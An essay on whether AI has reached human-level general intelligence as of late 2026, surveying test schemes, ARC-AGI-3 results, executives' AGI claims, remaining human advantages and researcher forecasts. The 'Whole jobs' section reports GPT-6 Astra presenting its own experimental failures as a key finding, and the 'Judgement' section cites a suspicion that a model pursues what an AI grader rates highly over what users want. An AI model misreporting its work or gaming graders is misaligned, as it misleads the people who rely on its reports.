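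A total can hide such a gap. A model with full marks for nine abilities and none for storage would score 90%, the same as a model with nine out of ten for every ability. The second might make a good trainee auditor, but the first would need somebody to explain the wholesaler's stock system again every morning because it stored nothing.

Combining the scores with a geometric mean instead of adding them would expose the zero, because the geometric mean multiplies all ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide two years of progress, and one mark out of ten for storage would lift GPT-5 from zero to 49%. Publishing all ten scores is more informative.

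The examination also caps the score for each subject. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, and a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten out of ten. The scores can therefore show where a machine is weaker than an educated adult, but not how far ahead it is elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out professional knowledge, so a machine that scores 100% might still be unable to audit a company.

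On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The memory score of zero is about a year old and may be out of date.

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier schemes, including this one, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. Their scheme has eight basic faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), and two that draw on several others, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, a machine and a large, representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The machine's score for that faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperformed.

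According to Burnell and colleagues, a machine that beats the median adult in all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real settings. At least half of adults would fail this standard, because half are below the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. They are related in people, so the real share would be larger, but a machine that passed would still have a better all-round profile than the typical adult.

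Burnell and colleagues illustrated their scheme with hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. An auditor uses these faculties to notice that she hasn't understood an answer, and to suspect that the finance director doesn't want her to understand it.

### Learning a game without the rules

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and the ARC tests grew out of this idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently.

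ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, is a collection of abstract, turn-based games, including a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players aren't told what the controls do or how to win, so they have to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Before releasing the test, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play and found that people could solve every game. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. Counting actions, unlike counting finished games, shows how much experience a player needed.

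In May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The lower score comes from the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. There, Astra could carry forward notes it chose to write, but the rest of its reasoning was lost after each request. The higher score comes from a set-up that used OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning between requests and condense it when it grew long.

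Reasoning for longer did not make up for losing earlier reasoning. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which discards earlier reasoning, and 98.6% when its reasoning was kept. At the lowest effort, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The standard set-up also cost more at the highest effort, $26,098 against $17,332, probably because Astra had to work out the same things repeatedly.

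So Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it is much less reliable at deciding which notes to leave for a successor that will have no other memory of the game.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. But the human players kept their memories between moves, so the set-up that also keeps a system's reasoning gives a fairer comparison with people. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing a whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes people more intelligent.

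In the fairer comparison, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. The human standard is fairly demanding because it excludes players who failed to complete the level.

Astra looks less efficient when measured by cost. The $17,332 would have paid ARC Prize's human testers for nearly 1,000 completed games. The count of actions also leaves out Astra's training, which involved far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But people start with years of experience handling objects and playing other games, and there is no agreed way to weigh one kind of preparation against the other.

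The memory that helped Astra so much only had to last for one game. An auditor has to remember the wholesaler's stock system a year later, which is closer to the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and closed, with fixed goals and rules under which the same action always has the same effect, whereas real work is open-ended.

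Earlier ARC tests give another reason for caution. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on the first ARC test and 2.55% on the third. This model's high score on the first test was therefore not proof of general intelligence. By 20 November, the same list showed leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring between 97% and 100% on the third test, though it does not show which set-up produced each score.

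ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI's ability to improve itself. The series is meant to find things that people learn easily and machines don't. As long as such things are easy to find, it makes sense to replace each test that machines pass, though this may look like moving the goalposts. If capable researchers tried for years and could no longer find any such things, that would be better evidence of AGI than a perfect score on any one test.

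### The argument from breadth

Four American academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI already existed. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. As Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego explains, they look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

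Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that leading models have reached the lower two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the highest of a machine because few people reach it.

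Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their replies to objections. They say a machine without a body can be intelligent, because the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence, although he dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. A machine without goals of its own can also be intelligent, like an oracle that answers accurately but only when asked. To have a model of the world, a machine only needs to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Nor does making things up rule out intelligence, they argue, since people also have false memories and assert them confidently.

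The reply about bodies is convincing for mental tasks. The reply about false memories misses an important difference that a Daily Nous reader pointed out. A philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, and her mistakes will mostly lie beyond that point. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes research that supports the reader. When people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, their verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. An auditor badly needs to recognise the limits of her knowledge so that she can decide where to look next.

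Chen and his colleagues also answer the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but if an employer asked both players to learn accounting, the difference in how they learn would matter a great deal. Chen and his colleagues are measuring intelligence by skills already acquired, which is what Chollet objected to. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, seven months later, answer the complaint much better than the argument in *Nature* does.

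The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more fundamental objection. A program could pass any test conducted by keyboard just by looking up its replies in a table that listed a suitable one for every possible conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table might be larger than the visible universe. He argues that the same behaviour can come from intelligence or from something else, so it matters how a system produces its answers.

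Maudlin's table would still count as a human-level machine, because such a machine only has to produce results, but his argument matters for testing. When a person passes a hard accounting exam, we reasonably assume that she can also read a map and follow a conversation, because these abilities go together in people. Nobody has shown that they go together in machines, so the same exam result is weaker evidence about what a machine will do outside the exam.

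Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar criticism of the *Nature* argument. They say it confuses success on tests with the flexibility that the word "general" originally implied, and that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. They cite medical models that still answered accurately when researchers removed essential information, but became unreliable when the questions were changed slightly. Such models are probably responding to something other than the patient's condition. However, they were writing before September, and ARC-AGI-3 tests performance in unfamiliar settings, which they said ordinary benchmarks rarely do.

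### “AGI has arrived”

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released Astra in early September, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He was especially impressed that Astra could work through spreadsheets and online forms, often at superhuman speed. That speed is useful, but a machine that was merely tireless would have it too.

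On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the critics of the *Nature* argument, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly had one, but that doesn't make his claim wrong.

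Huang had already said the same thing in March, six months earlier (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Two of the leading models still scored less than 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in May. What Huang meant by AGI in March can hardly have included learning an unfamiliar game as well as ordinary people do.

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this reply and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had worked with Hendrycks on the ten-part examination, but in September he appealed to a different list of ten tasks, taken from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of these describe superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because changing the test makes a critic almost as hard to answer as an executive who offers no test. But the earlier examination would not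 have made Huang's claim easier to settle, because Hendrycks and colleagues had published no score for Astra.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with many tests that researchers have proposed. One requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and another requires a machine to do ordinary jobs. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed ones.

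Astra's available scores were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematical problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The low scores show that Astra is below human level only if competent people score higher on the same tasks, which is why Burnell and colleagues insist on testing people under the same conditions.

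The AGI Society also warned against giving one system credit for another's work. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Combining the best results of several systems describes a set of abilities that no single existing system has.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that there may never be a single test for the whole. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. Its charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but what counts as valuable depends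 on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also spoken of systems “generally smarter than humans”, and she asked which humans, and smarter at what. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an “irrelevant marketing term”, but the company's president still used the term.

### One scale or many

Rebecca Johnson's questions may have no good answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence is a single scale with a human level marked on it. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that “smarter than humans” is meaningless for the same reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, any overall score depends on somebody's choices, because there are countless kinds of goals and environments and no neutral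 way to count or weight them.

GPT-5's score of 57% depends on Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to weight all the abilities equally. Giving double weight to mathematics and to reading and writing would have raised the score to 64%, while giving double weight to speed and storing memories would have lowered it to 50%. Neither choice is obviously worse than equal weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They argue that an excellent result on one test is weak evidence of broad ability in such a system, and that a ridiculous mistake is equally weak evidence against it. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. If Walsh found his task for an eight-year-old, he would have shown that Astra doesn't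 match every human ability, but not that it lacks general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* argument, similarly describes general intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another.

The objection is right about totals, but we can compare two systems without one. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks at least as high whatever weights we choose. The definition of a human-level machine also avoids totals. It requires the machine to match a competent adult on nearly every task, so brilliance at mathematics cannot make up for failing everywhere else.

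The remaining difficulty is the phrase “nearly all”, which depends on how tasks are counted. If every possible sum counted as a separate task, a pocket calculator could do nearly all tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that generality has a meaning only for a stated set of tasks, their frequencies, a measure of success and a budget. It also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. However, a small change can do this only to a system already close to the pass mark, because changing 1% of the tasks can lower the average success rate by at most one percentage point.

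In practice, the purpose of the comparison usually determines which tasks to compare. The wholesaler can list what its auditor does in a year, and an economist can use the tasks that people are paid to do. With such a list, "human-level" is a loose but usable comparison, much like "fluent in French".

Chilson, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Susan Schneider reject the idea that AI will progress from narrow to human-level to superhuman, passing through a stage at which it resembles a person. If abilities improve at very different rates, a machine will have surpassed people in most abilities long before its weakest one reaches human level and the machine counts as human-level overall.

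They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. The evidence for this is much weaker. The difference is a good reason to expect machines to have different weaknesses from people, but not to expect any particular weakness to last. In May 2026, learning an unfamiliar game looked like a clear example of a lasting human advantage. By September, the best score had risen from less than 1% to 62.7% in the standard set-up, and Astra needed fewer actions than people did when its reasoning was kept.

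## What do people still do better than machines?

A human advantage can disappear within months, so any list of what people do better needs a date. As of early December 2026, people are still better than machines at judging work that no program can grade, doing whole jobs, retaining what they learn at work, and handling physical objects. These gaps differ in size and in how fast they are closing.

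### Judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work that only people can mark. In one task, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. A useful evaluation measures an ability that matters, leaves no easy shortcut to a good score and separates strong models from weak ones. The designer has to foresee all this, because many faults appear only after someone runs the evaluation. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet the best models can finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

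The gap does seem to be narrowing. METR rated evaluation designs by models from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably the bar is passable work, and METR would need something better before using a design. Faisal adds that METR had only a few judgement tasks, so a year's improvement on one of them is weak evidence of a trend.

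METR (2026) found a similar split in a June progress report. Agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling an adversary, both of which an auditor needs when facing a dishonest finance director.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, describes several open-ended jobs that Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2. The model wrote a business plan that would have impressed him coming from a team of his MBA students. It also wrote a research paper on company registration fees, with an important question and a clever design. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. When Mollick asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught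 in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each fault on the website within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

Models are better at mathematics than at judgment, and much of the difference arises because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose that training a model to plan research takes a million attempts. A program, if one could score them, might need a few seconds for each. An expert who spent half an hour on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Waiting to see which plans succeed would take even longer, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Developers can use another model as the judge, but then training rewards whatever that model rates highly. thezvi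 suspects something similar happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

Judgement might still improve as a by-product of training on checkable tasks. Proving a hard theorem or repairing a large program requires deciding what to try and when to give up, so rewarding the finished result also rewards good decisions along the way. The quasi-Riemann proof looks like the product of such decisions. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that Fable 5 had judgement and taste that earlier models lacked. Cherny works for the company that sells the model, but he gave a concrete example. While debugging, Fable took measurements and confirmed that its repair worked before declaring success, without any instruction in the tool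 to do so.

Deciding how to prove a theorem is a different skill from deciding whether it is worth proving. Rewarding a finished proof trains only the first, because whoever set the problem has already decided that it was worth solving. Models' improvement on METR's evaluation-design task is the best evidence that they are also getting better at judging what is worth doing. It doesn't show that training on tasks with checkable results caused this, since developers also pay people to rate answers and have made many other changes to their models.

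### Whole jobs

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has been trying to automate its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the same list of requirements they would use for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

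Epoch repeated the trial in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although those two models lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Early results from another Epoch test, reported by Owen (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, indicate that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

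Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that machines can do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report, however good the rest of it was.

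Machines look much better on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3%, though better supporting software may explain part of the rise. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

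Epoch's score counts requirements met and the Remote Labor Index counts whole projects completed, so 65% on the first may be a worse result than 41.3% on the second. Suppose every project has ten independent requirements and missing any one makes the work unacceptable. A model that meets each requirement 65% of the time would complete only about 1% of projects. Going from 69% to 91.5% on each requirement, a moderate gain in quality, would raise the automation rate sixteenfold, from about 2.5% of projects to 41%.

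Some of the early failures were also fairly basic. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 35.7% of failures in the index involved incomplete or malformed work, and 45.6% involved work below a professional standard. Better checking can fix many missing pieces and broken files. If that accounts for much of the rise, the remaining projects may be harder to complete successfully.

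The index and Epoch's trial also differ in how much background knowledge they require. The index uses freelance briefs, which contain most of what matters because clients write them for strangers. Epoch's trial uses work done by Epoch's employees, who have to know the house style, remember what colleagues tried last month and find whatever nobody thought to mention. Epoch also drops tasks that machines can do. It removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the models' scores will stay below 100% however much of its work they take over.

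Models do much worse on tests that require them to find the relevant information themselves. OpenAI's GDPval, which covers work from many occupations, supplies all the necessary details in its prompts. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it while the effects of AI on the economy remained small. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, in which models have to find the details themselves. The best model completed 12% of the work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. One finance task, about the purchase of a snack company, required the model to search about 2,000 files, as a junior auditor might. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

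Such tests can also be too hard to represent ordinary work. Epoch AI raises this doubt about APEX-Agents, which tests the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers and includes some tasks made harder with language models. GDPx also favours demanding work and allows eight hours for each task by default. A model that scores zero on it may still be very useful to a junior auditor.

A project's size alone doesn't keep present models from completing it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts on a laptop. The project was huge, but engineers broadly agree on what an operating system should do, and anyone can see whether the laptop starts.

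Most office work is less well defined than the tasks used to test AI models. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original test tasks and real work. In the tests, automatic scoring reduced the need for value judgements, no task involved other agents, and mistakes or wasted resources seldom mattered much. OpenAI likewise reported in November that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on those tasks, according to Newsroom America.

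### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, and the improvement lasts. An auditor does better work in her second year with a wholesaler than in her first, because she already understands the stock system and has learned which of the warehouse manager's explanations to check. Most current models don't learn this way, because their weights stay fixed after training. Whatever a model works out during a job is lost when the text it was using is gone, unless other software saves it.

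Developers could continue training a model while it is in use, but a neural network tends to lose old knowledge as it learns new things. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number, then lost that ability while learning to add two. The same weights store everything the network has learned, so adjusting them for new examples disrupts what they stored before. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of the loss, but then even a small lesson takes a lot of computation.

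People seem to avoid this problem by learning at two speeds. The psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues proposed in 1995 that one part of the brain, the hippocampus, records events quickly, while the cortex absorbs them slowly, mixed with older memories. Present AI systems have rough equivalents in saved notes, which are quick to make, and occasional retraining, which is slow. They mostly lack a routine way to use retraining to absorb what is in the notes.

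Developers also have commercial reasons for this. A developer usually serves the same weights to many customers. Training a separate version for each would be expensive, and training a shared version on every customer's work could reveal one customer's secrets to another. A model that kept changing might also stop behaving as it did in its safety tests.

Notes are a good substitute when the lesson is a fact or a procedure. From them, a fresh copy of a model can learn how the wholesaler numbers its pallets, or that the finance director corrected a figure last March. Models can also take in many standing instructions. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the system prompt of Fable 5.2, which is the text it receives before a conversation starts, has about 950,000 characters, the length of a long novel.

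Notes cost money each time a model reads them, unlike a lesson stored in the weights. Developers charge by the token, a word or part of a word that averages about four characters in English. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, reading 950,000 characters costs about $1.90. Giving that much text to a fresh copy of the model for each of the wholesaler's two million invoices would cost $3.8 million, before any discount for repeated text.

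A skill is harder to put into notes than a fact. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model crammed in too much information, while one of Epoch's designers drew a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work. A staff designer has seen the same examples and also remembers the drafts that colleagues sent back. But that memory may not explain the difference, because a model with poor taste might have failed after any number of corrections.

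Models have made rapid progress at learning within a single job, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said in a comment printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that leading models had become more efficient at learning how to explore and solve unfamiliar environments.

Developers also release new models every few months and can train each one to avoid its predecessor's faults, which is a kind of learning. This should soon help with cluttered charts, since many customers dislike them. It does little for knowledge that only the wholesaler's staff have, such as why a certain supplier always invoices twice in December. For that, models still depend mainly on notes.

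### Physical work

Auditors sometimes leave the office to count stock, which in the wholesaler's warehouse might mean squeezing between pallets and opening a few boxes to check that the contents match the labels. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but much less time to refine abstract reasoning. The brain carries out the older skills unconsciously, so people find them easy but can't tell an engineer how they do them.

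With machine learning, engineers no longer have to write the skill down, but they do need examples. People have left an enormous amount of text but almost no record of how much force their fingers apply. Practice is also slow, because a robot has to move in real time and can break things, whereas a thousand copies of a model can attempt a proof at once. Engineers can speed up practice with simulated robots, but simulations don't reproduce friction, soft materials or worn parts perfectly.

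Robots with learned skills are nevertheless doing factory work. At Mercedes-Benz, a Google DeepMind system called Gemini Robotics 2.5 has sorted parts on working production lines and succeeded 96% of the time, according to PYMNTS. At that rate, it would fail with about 40 of every 1,000 parts, which might be tolerable if the robot could try again, but not if the wrong part reached a car. Sorting parts is also a much narrower task than tidying a kitchen.

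RoboDojo, a test of how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, offers evidence of a more general skill. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times. In an announcement quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic showed the model operating real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and said its skills extended to tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

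This is good evidence that general training can improve physical skill, which would make the shortage of recorded movements less of an obstacle. It is weaker evidence about everyday work, because a simulated robot doesn't wear out and a video of successful attempts doesn't show how many others failed. The gap is closing quickly in simulation, but a robot would need to do far more than sort parts to take over the auditor's stock count.

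### Do the gaps share one cause?

Scarce feedback could explain much of people's advantage in all four areas. Nobody can quickly tell a model whether it has chosen a good research direction, a robot can make only as many attempts as time allows, and whole jobs contain many decisions whose effects appear months later. People face the same shortage, but they retain what they learn from each result. An auditor might find out only once a year how her estimates of bad debts turned out, but after twenty years she would have twenty lessons about each long-standing client. A machine that learned on the job could do the same, and its copies could share their lessons. Progress in lasting learning might therefore also improve machines' judgement and their ability to do whole jobs.

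But some failures have little to do with feedback. Fable 5.2's training text almost certainly contains many complaints about papers that are too long. GPT-6 Astra could probably have explained, if asked, why an experiment needs checking when 22% of its runs return nothing. Both models failed to apply something they very likely knew. To apply knowledge, a model has to notice that it is relevant, and more lessons might not teach that.

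### A list from 2009

In *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, McClelland (2009) illustrated this kind of noticing with a story about bridge. Dave, an expert, is about to play a hand that looks easy. Al, another expert, has seen everybody's cards and stays to watch. Dave reasons that Al would have lost interest if the hand were really easy, so he looks for something that could go wrong. He finds one unlikely danger, guards against it and wins. McClelland's bridge program could not have done this, since it had no information about Al's presence and could not have used it anyway. McClelland saw no simple fix, because a program designed to consider every possible hint might never stop searching.

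Language models don't need to search in that way, because anything in their text can influence what they write next. They can now use a stray fact as Dave did, but they still miss important hints too often to be relied on. ShellBench, described in UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, tests agents on personal tasks that involve emails, calendars, chats and outdated information. In 79.5% of cases, the agents failed to account for someone having to collect a child from school. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

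The rest of McClelland's list has aged unevenly.

| What machines lacked in 2009 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects as well as people do | Machines match people on long-standing tests |
| Understanding language as well as people do | Machines match people on long-standing tests |
| Planning and acting suitably in context | Much better, but unreliable in everyday tasks |
| Creativity and insight | New proofs of famous conjectures, with little sign yet of new concepts |
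| Independence from the programmer | Models find methods that nobody wrote into them, but learn little that lasts while at work |
| Purposefulness | Agents pursue a goal for days, usually one that a person chose |

In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) confirms the entries on objects and language and already concludes that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. Models had quickly disproved many prominent claims about what AI could not do.

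McClelland was less sceptical than his list might suggest. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁸ multiplications a second and expected computers to reach that speed before 2030; a supercomputer did so in 2022. He thought researchers would also need a better account of the problems the mind solves, better algorithms, different computer architectures and an understanding of how upbringing, culture and education shape the mind. Developers have since found much better algorithms, adopted highly parallel chips and given models a good deal of human culture by training them on what people have written. McClelland had hoped for systems that could benefit from experience as a growing child does, and models' weakness in lasting learning suggests that text only partly substitutes for that experience.

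Specific claims about what machines can't do have therefore held up badly compared with broad ones. This is partly because developers can train towards anything described precisely enough to test, and partly because people can change what they mean by a word such as "judgement" as machines improve, until it covers only what machines still do badly. Anyone who claims that machines lack judgement should say what result would refute the claim. If METR's staff began using evaluations designed by models, and Epoch accepted a model's research plans without correction, the claim would be hard to defend for that kind of work.

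## What do researchers and forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

At the end of 2024, machine-learning researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the even-odds date was 2098, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event.

Both dates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third and largest survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in the autumn of 2023. It defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor is achieved when people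 could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the surveyors told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

Each respondent supplied three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the years in which the average probability reaches 50%.

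| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which covered 352 researchers. The latest came out in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its results. For this survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 replies. It thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Those people know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the most to gain from optimism.

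Even with a single definition, the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when Grace and colleagues gave them probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The 2047 date combines the two forms with equal weight.

### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for tasks and occupations differ so much. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. No similar questions came before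 the one about tasks.

This probably explains a good deal. Machines can't do every occupation until they can do the hardest one, and someone who has just named a hard one will have it in mind. "Every task" is an equally demanding standard, but people can easily picture many tasks that look feasible and overlook the few that don't.

The hard cases people named were mostly mental work. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers and the sciences second with 77, ahead of healthcare and management.

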